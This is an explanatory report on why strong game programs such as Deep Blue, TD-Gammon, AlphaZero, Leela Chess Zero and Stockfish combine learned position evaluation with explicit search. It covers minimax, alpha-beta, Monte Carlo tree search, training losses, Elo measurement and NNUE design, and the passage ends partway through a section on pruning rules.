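# Why game-playing AI kept explicit search after learning to evaluate positions

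## Search and evaluation, the two parts of a game program

For decades, programmers built strong programs for games such as chess, Go and backgammon from two parts, search and an evaluation function. Before each move, search tries out continuations to compute what could follow from each candidate. The evaluation function scores a position without looking any further ahead. Programmers once wrote both parts by hand, but most of the strongest programs now use a learned evaluation function. Most of the strongest programs also still search while they play, even though learning might have made search unnecessary. A program that judged every position correctly would have no reason to calculate. The reasons programs still search bear on a debate about AI agents, whose builders surround a learned model with hand-written control loops, tools and checks, and disagree about how long the models will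 need them.

### The game tree

The game tree has the current position at its root and a branch for every legal move. Each branch leads to a new position with branches of its own, until every path ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A computer that could visit the whole tree would play perfectly by working backward from the finished games and marking each earlier position as won, drawn or lost.

A chess program cannot search every line of play to the end of the game. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the number of lines in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the paper that laid out the design of chess programs for decades. He took 30 legal moves as typical, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first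 move.

There are far fewer positions than move sequences, because many orders of moves lead to the same position. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the nine squares allow at most 19,683 arrangements of marks but 362,880 sequences for filling them. Even so, chess has too many positions for a table listing the right move in each one. Shannon estimated the number at roughly 10^43. Plaat's textbook on game programs, *Learning to Play* (2020), gives 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go.

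Some games can be played perfectly by looking only one move ahead. In Nim, players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Shannon used this rule as an example of an exact evaluation function. A Nim program only has to try each legal move, apply the rule to the result, and pick a move that leaves the opponent in a losing position. Chess positions also have exact values in principle, but nobody knows a practical way to compute them.

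A program that could search to the end of the game would not need evaluation, and one with exact evaluation would need to search only one move ahead. Chess and Go programs can neither search to the end nor evaluate positions exactly, so they stop the search early and score the positions they have reached.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

Shannon's illustrative scoring formula for chess counts 200 points for the king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king's value is so high that losing it outweighs any other gain. The formula takes off half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move, then subtracts the other side's total, calculated the same way. Shannon called the half-point and tenth-point values rough estimates.

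Minimax turns such scores into a choice of move. It assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so each candidate move is worth only as much as its worst outcome. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. A deeper search works back from the final positions to the current one, taking the maximum score where the program moves and the minimum where the opponent moves. Minimax suits games in which both players see everything. Players in poker and Stratego have hidden information, so those games need other methods.

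Programmers measure search depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. With w moves available at each turn, minimax scores w^d positions at a depth of d plies, so the work grows exponentially with depth.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with far less work, because it skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose the program is choosing between moves A and B:

- Move A allows two replies, worth 3 and 5 to the program. The opponent will choose the 3, so A is worth 3.
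- The program turns to move B, and the first reply it examines is worth 2. The opponent can therefore hold B to 2 or less.
- B's other replies need no look. If one is worth 10, the opponent will avoid it; if one is worth −4, B is only worse. Either way A is better.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it had started with B, it would have had no 3 to compare with and would have had to examine every reply to both moves. With the best move always first, the number of scored positions falls to about the square root of w^d. For ten moves a turn and six plies, Plaat's formula gives 1,999 positions where minimax scores a million. A program with good ordering can therefore look about twice as deep in the same time. To find a good order, a program searches to one ply, then two, then three, and at each stage first tries the moves that came out best in the shallower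 search. According to Plaat, strong programs have the best move first at more than 90 percent of positions. In Go, where this style of search worked badly, programmers turned after 2006 to Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one path at a time and more often visits moves that look promising.

### The horizon problem

Stopping a search in the middle of an exchange can produce a misleading score. If White captures a queen with a queen and the search stops there, the formula puts White nine points ahead, even though Black recaptures on the next move. Shannon concluded that a program should follow exchanges through and apply its formula only once the position is quiet. Later programs did this with an extra search, usually limited to captures, starting where the main search stopped.

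That repair leaves a subtler failure, in which a program delays a loss past the end of its search and counts it as avoided. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retells a classic example from the doctoral thesis of Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion. White's bishop stands where Black's pawns are certain to trap it. A program that looks three plies ahead, and then follows only captures, finds a line that starts with a pawn push. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats, and the three plies are used up. Black could then trap the bishop by advancing a pawn, but the extra search skips that move because it isn't a capture. The program therefore counts one pawn lost and the bishop saved. It gives up the pawn, and on its next turn the bishop is still doomed. For the same reason, it would then give up a rook for a lesser piece to delay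 the loss again.

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, traced such errors to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending the search, so changing either one can fix them. A search a few plies deeper would find the trap, though a longer delay could hide it from that search too. An evaluation that recognized a trapped bishop would give the right score without a deeper search.

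Searching deeper does not guarantee better play. Minimax passes single scores up the tree without averaging out their errors, so a deeper search over noisy scores can in theory make the noise worse, an effect called search pathology. Plaat reports that this seldom happens in practice, but that is an observation about the games people play, and the algorithm does not guarantee it.

### Measuring strength

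Most comparisons between programs use Elo ratings. The rating difference between two players predicts the expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. For a player rated d points above the opponent the formula is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The expected score does not distinguish wins from draws, since 64 points out of 100 games could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws. Lopsided matches also give poor estimates of a rating gap. A score of 99 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 800 Elo points and 99.5 to about 920, so a single draw in place of a loss changes the estimate by about 120.

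Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful, because adding 500 points to everyone in a closed pool would not change any predicted result. A rating of 3000 from matches among chess programs is therefore not comparable to a rating of 3000 from human tournaments unless enough games link the two pools. The time allowed per move also matters, especially when measuring how much search adds, because a program that searches gets stronger with more time.

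### From Shannon to Deep Blue

Shannon distinguished two ways to search. A type A program examines every line to a fixed depth. He expected it to be slow and weak. Searching three moves by each side required about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond. A type B program follows forcing lines, such as checks and captures, further than others and drops pointless moves early. Human masters seemed to work this way. Shannon cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a master considered 44 positions before choosing a move.

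For a time, raw search depth worked better than Shannon had expected. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* describes how Belle, a machine built for deep search, convincingly won a playoff against one of the few selective programs left. It treats the result as evidence that depth can more than make up for missing knowledge.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, searched both deeply and selectively. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of that match. A three-minute search covered every line to about 12 plies. At 30 moves a turn, plain minimax would need to examine some 5 × 10^17 positions to reach that depth, but Deep Blue could examine only about 2 × 10^10 in three minutes, so it depended on alpha-beta pruning. It also gave up about two plies of full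 coverage to follow forcing lines much further. Its builders estimated that, on a smaller version of the machine, some lines in a 12-ply search ran to 40 plies.

Deep Blue's evaluation recognized about 8,000 features, from a piece on a particular square to the safety of the king, and included a table for trapped bishops. People designed and tuned most of these features by hand, helped by one automated tool that flagged unreliable features and another that adjusted weights for the pawns that shelter a king. After Kasparov won a first match in 1996, the team judged the search good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation. Campbell and colleagues, who built the program, credit the result of the rematch to no single factor, though this is their judgment and not a measurement of what each part contributed.

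They also explain that in ordinary software, an evaluation that uses more knowledge takes longer to compute, so the program searches fewer positions and may play worse overall. Deep Blue avoided this trade-off because its evaluation ran on special chips and took a fixed amount of time, but nobody could add a feature to the evaluation once the chips were made.

### TD-Gammon and a learned evaluation

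Shannon noted that his chess machine would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a second program that would adjust the weights in the evaluation formula based on game results, but thought the methods then available impractical. The most striking early success for learning came in backgammon, partly because deep search was so unpromising there. The dice allow 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so the tree branches several hundred ways at every ply.

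Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself, starting from random weights. For each position the network puts out an estimate Y of the result. The training rule adjusts the weights w so that each estimate moves toward the one that follows it:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

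α sets the size of the step, and ∇Y(k) is the direction in weight space that raises the estimate at step k. λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back in the game a correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1), and over many games information about winning and losing spreads back to earlier positions.

With only the raw board as input, the network matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program trained on expert games. When he added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, it played far better than all earlier programs. Learning replaced the scoring formula, but the inputs still contained human knowledge.

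The network's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, too large an error for master play. Tesauro's explanation for its strength is that it could still rank moves well because the positions a player chooses among are much alike. The errors on them are therefore nearly equal and cancel when the positions are compared.

TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991. Version 2.0 added a two-ply search and lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 later lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. We can't tell from these results how much search contributed, because version 2.0 had also trained for much longer and the samples are small. The program's mistakes are more informative. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's top players, rated its positional judgment above his own but found it weaker in technical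 positions, where a human could calculate the answer. Tesauro expected a third ply of search to remove many of its technical endgame errors. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) also reports that the network's judgment rivaled that of human experts before any look-ahead, and that adding a shallow search made it play better.

### Three separate questions

TD-Gammon 2.0 both learned and searched, so it was not the opposite of Deep Blue, which relied on search. Three properties of a program vary independently: whether its evaluation is learned, whether it uses search in training, and whether it searches during play.

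Programs began using search in training early on. In *TDLeaf(λ)*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver adapted Tesauro's learning method to programs that use minimax, and their chess program KnightCap learned its evaluation this way while playing on an internet chess server. The method corrects the evaluation of the position at the end of the line the search expects, rather than the position on the board. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning* credits Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program that learned, with solving the same problem before them.

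| Program | Learned evaluation? | Search in training? | Search in play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Mostly no; two automated tuning aids | No training by self-play | Yes, about 12 plies and forcing lines beyond |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | Yes | No | No; one score for each legal move |
| TD-Gammon 2.0 | Yes | No | Yes, two plies |
| KnightCap | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This report classes TD-Gammon 1.0 as playing without search because the program does not build a tree of continuations. It tries each legal move once and scores the resulting position, a minimal look-ahead that some authors count as a one-ply search.

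The table omits networks that use search in training but not in play. Such a network can choose moves from its outputs alone, but much of its skill can still come from search, because a searching program produced the examples it learned from. If it plays well, that shows a program can do without search during play. A match between the finished network and a searching opponent cannot show whether anyone could have trained the network without search.

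## AlphaZero: tree search guided by a learned network

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, uses a neural network to guide its search during both training and play. It descends from AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Plaat recalls that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away. AlphaGo trained first on records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned only by playing itself, and AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that starts with the rules of each game but no opening book, endgame tables or piece values.

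### One network with two outputs

TD-Gammon's network estimated how a game would end. AlphaZero's network does the same and also proposes moves. For a position s it computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where θ stands for the network's weights. The policy p gives each legal move a probability. The value v estimates the result for the player about to move, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. Programmers call the two output branches the policy head and the value head, because both sit on the same body of shared layers.

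For chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Each of the last eight positions has fourteen grids recording the pieces and any repetition, and seven more grids hold facts such as castling rights. The policy head assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets those of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

A full search examines w^d positions, where w is the number of moves at each turn and d is the depth. The policy output reduces the effective w by focusing most of the search on a few likely moves. The value output reduces d because the search can stop and score a position long before the game ends.

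### One simulation

The program builds its tree one path at a time, and each pass is a simulation. For every move in the tree it stores the probability P that the policy gave the move, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions that those visits reached. A simulation has four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the position on the board, the program follows the move with the highest selection score, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
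2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move.
3. Evaluation. It runs the network once on the new position. The policy output supplies P for the new moves, and the value output scores the position. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the exact result instead.
4. Backup. It goes back along the path, adds one to each move's visit count and averages the new value into each Q. A good position for one player is bad for the other, so the sign of the value flips at every ply.

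Earlier Go programs of this kind evaluated a position by playing quick, partly random moves to the end of the game and noting who won. One such game gives little information, so they needed many. AlphaGo still played some of these games, but AlphaGo Zero replaced them with a single run of the network.

The selection score decides where the search goes. Silver and colleagues describe it in words, as a preference for moves with a high value, a high probability and few visits so far. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, who trained a program of the AlphaZero type on one machine, writes it out:

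score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N(parent) / (1 + N(a))

- Q(a) is the average value that search has found so far for move a.
- P(a) is the probability that the policy gave the move before any search.
- N(a) is the number of visits to the move, and N(parent) the number of visits to the position in which the player chooses it.
- c is a constant that sets how much the second term counts. Braun uses 1.5.

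The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is an exploration bonus that starts in proportion to the probability the policy gives the move, shrinks each time the search visits that move, and grows slowly while the search visits others.

### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with policy probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every visit to A returns −0.2, every visit to B returns +0.5 and every visit to C returns 0, although in a real search these values would change as the tree deepened. The constant c is 1.5, and Q is 0 for a move without visits. The network's first evaluation of the parent position counts as one visit, so N(parent) is 1 when the first simulation starts.

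| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.21 | B |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.26 | B |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | B |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.34 | A |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.37 | B |

In the first simulation no move has been visited, so the policy alone determines the choice and the search visits A. The visit returns −0.2, A's score halves, and the search visits B next. By the fifth simulation, A's exploration bonus has grown enough that the search visits A again and gets the same poor value. After six simulations A has two visits, B has four and C has none. The program plays the most visited move, which is B, although the network alone would have played A.

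Visit counts are a safer basis for choosing a move than average values, because a move can have a high average after one lucky visit but collects many visits only if its average stays high.

C would get its first visit in the 18th simulation, after four visits to A and 13 to B. The bonus of an unvisited move grows without limit, so the search eventually tries every legal move, but this can take a very long time. If the policy gives a move a probability of one in a thousand and the best-known move averages +0.2, the unvisited move's bonus needs to exceed 0.2, and 1.5 × 0.001 × √N(parent) reaches that only after about 18,000 visits to the parent. A winning move with a very low policy probability can therefore go unexamined for a whole search. Alpha-beta search without selective shortcuts would at least have examined it.

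The starting value for unvisited moves also affects the search. Zero is optimistic in a losing position, so the search tries one new move after another. Braun's program starts unvisited moves slightly below the parent's estimated value, which keeps the search on moves it has already begun.

### Averages in place of minimax

Alpha-beta search passes the best or worst score up the tree, while AlphaZero's search passes up an average. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging is why a neural network could work so well in AlphaZero's search. A large network can judge subtle positions, but it sometimes makes gross errors. Suppose a search has scored a hundred positions after some move, 99 correctly at 0 and one wrongly at +0.9. The error raises the average by less than 0.01, but minimax may score the move at +0.9 if the program can force the game into the misjudged position.

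Averaging makes a move look much too good at first if the opponent has one strong reply among thirty harmless ones. The search corrects this because it chooses the opponent's moves by the same selection rule, applied from the opponent's side, so it visits the strong reply more often and the average falls.

Silver and colleagues offered this explanation but did not test it separately. It fitted the results at the time, when alpha-beta programs with neural networks had lost out to those with faster handwritten formulas. Stockfish later succeeded with a learned evaluation inside alpha-beta search, so the difficulty of combining the two was not general.

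### Search results as training data

AlphaZero produces its own training examples by playing both sides of a game. At each move it runs 800 simulations and picks a move at random in proportion to the visit counts. When the game ends, it stores three things for each position: the position itself, the share of visits that each move received (π), and the final result from that player's side (z). Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

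l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value output toward the game's result, and the second pulls the policy output toward the visit shares. The third, with a small constant k, keeps the weights from growing large.

In the example above, the policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the visit shares were one third, two thirds and zero. The second term starts at 0.97 and falls to its minimum of 0.64 when the policy matches the shares. Training on this position lowers the probabilities of A and C and raises that of B. If the network had estimated v at +0.1 and the player later lost the game, the first term would be (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21, and training would push v down.

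The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with B as its first choice and can spend its 800 simulations looking further along that line. It finds new corrections, which become new training targets, so the same search both picks the moves and helps train the network. Without any search, the visit shares would simply be the policy's own probabilities, the second term of the loss would not change the network, and the network would learn only from game results.

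AlphaZero learns from its own games, so it could settle into a narrow repertoire. To help prevent this, during self-play it picks moves randomly in proportion to their visits and adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the root of each search. In matches it drops this randomness and always plays the most visited move.

Generating the training games took far more hardware than training the network on them. For each of chess, shogi and Go, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The chess run lasted nine hours and produced 44 million games. In test games played at one second a move, AlphaZero's rating passed that of Stockfish, the open-source chess program that had won a leading computer championship in 2016, after about four hours of training.

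### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

DeepMind's Go results gave an early measure of how much search adds during play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training. When the same network played its most probable move without any search, its rating was about 3,055. This was slightly below the 2015 version, AlphaGo Fan, at 3,144, and well below the version that beat Lee Sedol, at 3,739.

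The gap of roughly 2,130 points is too large to take literally. By the rating formula, the network alone would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full system, and nobody could check that in a direct match. The estimated gap depends on opponents of intermediate strength that link the two ratings. The same caution applies to the 100–0 win that Google DeepMind (2017) reported over an earlier AlphaGo.

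Even the 3,055 owes something to search, since the network learned from a searching player's games.

### The match against Stockfish

Silver and colleagues then played AlphaZero against the strongest program they could find in each game, in 100-game matches at one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
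| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | none possible | 40 |

AlphaZero lost no games in its 100-game chess match against Stockfish, but its score corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo. It won 28 games, 25 of them with the white pieces.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. In shogi, it examined about 40,000 a second, compared with 35 million for Elmo. AlphaZero compensated by being more selective about which positions it examined and by evaluating each one more accurately. This approach is close to the selective "type B" program that Shannon had thought more promising than one that examined every line.

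The number of positions each program searched does not measure its computing effort, though, because one run of AlphaZero's network takes vastly more arithmetic than one evaluation by Stockfish's formula. The two programs also ran on different hardware, four TPUs for AlphaZero and 64 processor threads for Stockfish, and there is no agreed way to judge whether those resources were equal.

Chess programmers disputed other conditions as well:

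- Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. That is about 15 bytes for each position it searched in a single second of a sixty-second turn, so it must have thrown away and repeated a good deal of work.
- Stockfish's programmers had put effort into deciding when to think longer. A fixed minute for every move made that skill useless.
- The settings that Silver and colleagues list for Stockfish include no opening book, which chess programs normally use in tournaments.

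Silver and colleagues' other results partly answer the third objection. AlphaZero also won 100-game matches from each of the twelve most popular human openings. It gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, which contradicted a widespread belief that alpha-beta search was the better method for chess. The memory objection applies to this comparison too, because a small table hurts a program more the longer it thinks.

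The preprint had not been peer reviewed. VentureBeat reported that a peer-reviewed paper followed in *Science* about a year later, with a longer match on settings closer to those of a championship. AlphaZero won that match too. The conditions of the first match probably inflated AlphaZero's margin, but they do not account for its win.

AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to build its search tree. Its successor, MuZero, removed this requirement by learning a model of the game.

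### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Volunteers rebuilt it as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows the same training loop and has often finished just behind Stockfish in computer championships. Its developers have published how much computation the training loop requires and how much a better network improves the full engine's play.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that generating training games takes by far the most computation, because each position requires hundreds of runs of the network. Leela's April 2024 training run used a 100-million-parameter network and searched 600 nodes (positions in the search tree) per move. For *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) used 500 million Leela games of about 200 positions each. If Leela searched 600 nodes for each of those 100 billion positions,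 generating the games took up to 60 trillion runs of the network. Monroe and Chalmers's training run processed about 15 billion positions, so on that estimate the games required roughly 4,000 runs for each position in training, although processing a training position takes several times more computation than a single run.

Both papers avoid generating new self-play games by reusing games that Leela had already played. The new network learns from the stored visit counts and results. This is distillation, with a searching player as the stronger system. Monroe and colleagues found in initial experiments that networks reached almost the same strength whether the stored games came from an older type of network or from one like their own. They infer that the strength of the searching player matters much more than the design of the network inside it. Their largest network also became stronger than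 the one that had generated its examples. This is possible because the new network copies what its predecessor chose after 600 nodes of search, rather than what the predecessor would have chosen without search.

Chessformer is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. AlphaZero used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods of squares. That suits Go better than chess, where a bishop in one corner can attack a piece in the opposite corner. Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and lets each square use information from all the others, with a learned adjustment for how squares relate in the current position.

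To measure the gain in playing strength, Monroe and colleagues put two networks into the same Leela engine: a Chessformer with 191 million parameters and a convolutional network with 195 million that Leela had used in tournaments. The networks played 2,000 games at each of three time limits, expressed as the number of simulations the convolutional network could run in a whole game.

| Simulations per game (older network) | Chessformer's wins, draws, losses | Gain in Elo |
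|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 846, 931, 223 | 112 ± 7 |
| 320,000 | 806, 1,008, 186 | 111 ± 7 |
| 640,000 | 779, 1,031, 190 | 105 ± 7 |

For comparison, Stockfish gained 46 points in a similar test over about 14 months of development, from version 16 to version 17. Leela versions with Chessformer networks also beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

The gain hardly changed when thinking time quadrupled, shrinking by at most a few points. If search could make up for a weak evaluation, the better network's advantage should have shrunk noticeably as both sides searched more. Part of the gain may come from speed. One run of the Chessformer takes about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 12.5 billion for the older network, so the newer engine may also have searched more positions in the same time. The match does not separate this effect from that of better evaluation.

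### Self-play on one machine

Braun's program shows how cheap the method has become. He trained a network of 6.3 million parameters from random weights in two and a half days on one rented machine with eight consumer graphics cards. The final run cost $43.20, excluding earlier experiments, and produced 3.25 million games, about a fourteenth as many as AlphaZero's training.

Braun tested the finished network at five levels of search against Stockfish 13, which he limited to fixed numbers of positions per move. The rating scale comes from a published calibration of those limits, so the ratings are not comparable to AlphaZero's or to human ratings.

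| Searches a move | Elo on Braun's scale | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None, policy only | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search adds almost 1,600 points in total, half of them in the first hundred simulations. Each tenfold increase after that adds less. Each rating comes from a match of 100 games and has an error of about 50 points either way. At 100 simulations, a match against a second opponent gave a rating 128 points lower, so the individual gains are less precise than they look. The two deepest settings also ran several simulations at the same time, which slightly reduces strength.

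In a separate test with one frozen network and one opponent, each doubling of the search in the middle of the range added about 81 points. At 600 simulations, the program chose the same move as its 10,000-simulation search in only 72 percent of positions. The training targets therefore often differed from what a deeper search would have recommended, but the network still improved by copying them.

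When training his networks, Braun tried giving more search simulations to hard positions and fewer to easy ones. The resulting visit counts matched those of very deep searches better than visit counts from a uniform budget of the same size, but networks trained on them were 60 to 100 points weaker. One explanation he offers is that shallow searches on easy positions mostly return the policy the network already has, so training on them adds little. His final recipe gives every position the same number of simulations and trains more often on the positions where search changed the network's probabilities most.

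Another failure came from saving computation on long endgames. An earlier version searched them lightly and left them out of the main training examples. The network then failed to finish winning positions before the move limit, and a shallow search decided the results of unfinished games. At the worst point, 27 to 32 percent of games hit the limit, and more than a third of new training examples used results decided this way. The network trained on these results then played the next games, which reinforced the error. Play recovered after Braun restored full search in endgames and changed several other settings, but he did not separate their effects.

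He also tested whether more search could make up for a smaller network. He distilled the finished network into one with about 470,000 parameters, less than a thirteenth of its size. With 100,000 searches a move, the small network reached 2,873, about the same as the large one with 1,000. In a related test with an earlier pair of networks, the smaller one trailed by 176 points when both had 25 searches and by 258 when both had 250.

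## Stockfish: a learned evaluation inside the old search

AlphaZero introduced a new evaluation function and a new kind of search together, so its win over Stockfish could not show which mattered more. Stockfish's developers later changed only the evaluation. In August 2020 they added a small neural network to score positions and kept alpha-beta search, and the program gained about 90 Elo points. Version 19, released in September 2026, still combines a network with alpha-beta search.

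### How the network scores a position

The network is an NNUE, short for efficiently updatable neural network. Its inputs are yes-or-no facts that pair the king's square with one other piece, such as "my king is on e1 and my knight is on g1". According to *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), an article on the mathematics blog cp4space, the version that Stockfish adopted in 2020 has 40,960 such pairs, because the king and the other piece can each stand on 64 squares and the other piece is one of ten kinds (five types, mine or the opponent's). The design came from shogi and kept one unused slot for each king square, which brings the total to 41,024.

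The network holds this list twice, once for each king, and uses the same weights to turn each list into 256 numbers. Three much smaller layers then reduce these 512 numbers to a single score.

| Layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights | Size of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, used once for each king | 41,024 | 256 | 10,502,144 | 16 bits |
| Second | 512 | 32 | 16,384 | 8 bits |
| Third | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 8 bits |
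| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 | 8 bits |

More than 99 percent of the weights are in the first layer, and the program almost never has to use all of them. Only pieces on the board activate inputs, so at most 30 of the 41,024 inputs are active for each king. Each of the 256 numbers is the sum of the active inputs' weights, plus a constant. When a piece moves, the program adjusts the old sums instead of recalculating them.

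In this example, the white king is on e1 and one of the 256 sums on White's side is 40. The weights are invented, and the example leaves out Black's moves.

- White's knight goes from g1 to f3. The input for the knight on g1, with a weight of −12, switches off, and the input for the knight on f3, with a weight of +25, switches on. The new sum is 40 + 12 + 25 = 77.
- The knight captures a pawn on e5. The knight's f3 input switches off (25), its e5 input switches on (+31), and the input for the captured pawn switches off (+9). The new sum is 77 − 25 + 31 − 9 = 74.
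- White's king steps from e1 to e2. Every input on White's side includes the king's square, so all of them change. The program has to rebuild the sum from the weights of every piece left on the board.

A quiet move therefore takes two additions or subtractions for each of a king's 256 sums, or 1,024 for both kings. A capture takes 1,536. A king move takes up to 7,680 on the moving king's side and none on the other, because neither list counts the kings among the other pieces. Multiplying out the whole first layer for both kings would take about 21 million multiplications.

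In lucasart's forum thread *Don't understand NNUE* (2020), the chess programmer H. G. Muller pointed out that NNUE's first layer is close to an old technique. Chess programs had long used tables that give a piece a value for each square, sometimes with a separate table for each king position, and had updated the sum of these values move by move. NNUE keeps 256 such sums instead of one, and a small network combines them.

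Before the small network starts, the program clips each sum to the range from 0 to 127, so that −20 becomes 0 and 140 becomes 127. Without clipping, the whole network would amount to one large sum, and no fact about one piece could change the value of another. The later layers also multiply, add and clip. Almost all of their inputs may change after any move, so they can't use the running-sum trick and have to be small. They also use only small whole numbers, which an ordinary processor can multiply 32 at a time with a single instruction.

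The network gets no information about castling rights or about a pawn that has just moved two squares. According to cp4space, this omission does little harm because the search applies the full rules when it generates moves and uses the network only for approximate scores. Stockfish also scales the network's score toward zero as a game approaches fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, after which a player can claim a draw.

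### Why a small network suits alpha-beta

Stockfish searches one line of play at a time. It makes a move, updates the running sums, and in most positions runs the small layers to get a score. Where the search has reached its planned depth and the captures have run out, minimax passes this score back up the tree. Higher in the tree, the score helps the program decide which moves to skip. After searching a move, the program takes it back and tries the next one.

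Consecutive positions in such a search usually differ by a move or two, and NNUE can evaluate these with little computation. Alpha-beta search saves effort because a score from one line can rule out the next, so the program needs each score before it chooses where to search. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast only when it handles many positions together, and it takes several microseconds to start a job. A machine that searches 50 million positions a second on 64 threads has about 1.3 microseconds per thread for each position. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, the GPU's startup delay makes it impractical for such a small network.

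Large networks, by contrast, need far more computation for each position. One run of Leela's Chessformer network takes roughly 400,000 times as many arithmetic operations as the 2020 NNUE needs after a quiet move. A program with such a large network has to search few positions, as Monte Carlo tree search does. That search can also send the GPU several positions from different parts of its tree at once. At the time of cp4space's article, Leela evaluated about 40,000 positions a second and Stockfish 50 million.

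Searching more positions and using a larger network prevent different kinds of mistakes. *Evolution of a Chess Fish*, an explanatory article on Chess.com, observes that Stockfish with NNUE rarely loses through tactics because it checks so many positions, while larger networks such as Leela's hold more positional knowledge. A program can discover a misjudged piece exchange by searching a few plies further, but a slow positional mistake may take thirty plies to show, so a better evaluation is the only practical way to avoid it.

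### Two pruning rules

Exact alpha-beta search skips only the lines that cannot affect the result. Looking dozens of plies ahead requires skipping far more, so Stockfish also skips lines that probably don't matter. People wrote the rules for choosing those lines, and learning has not replaced them.

Null-move pruning tests a position by letting the side to move skip its turn. Suppose Black already has a line elsewhere that limits White to +0.5, and the search reaches a position where White seems to be a rook ahead. The program skips White's turn, searches the result several plies less deeply than it normally would, and gets +3.8 for White. White's best real move should do even better than passing, so Black would never enter this position. The program drops it without searching White's thirty or so moves at full depth.

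The argument fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse and passing would be better. Zugzwang is rare in the middlegame but common in endings with only kings and pawns. Programs therefore usually switch the rule off when the player to move has only a king and pawns, and some check the result with an ordinary search when an error would matter most.

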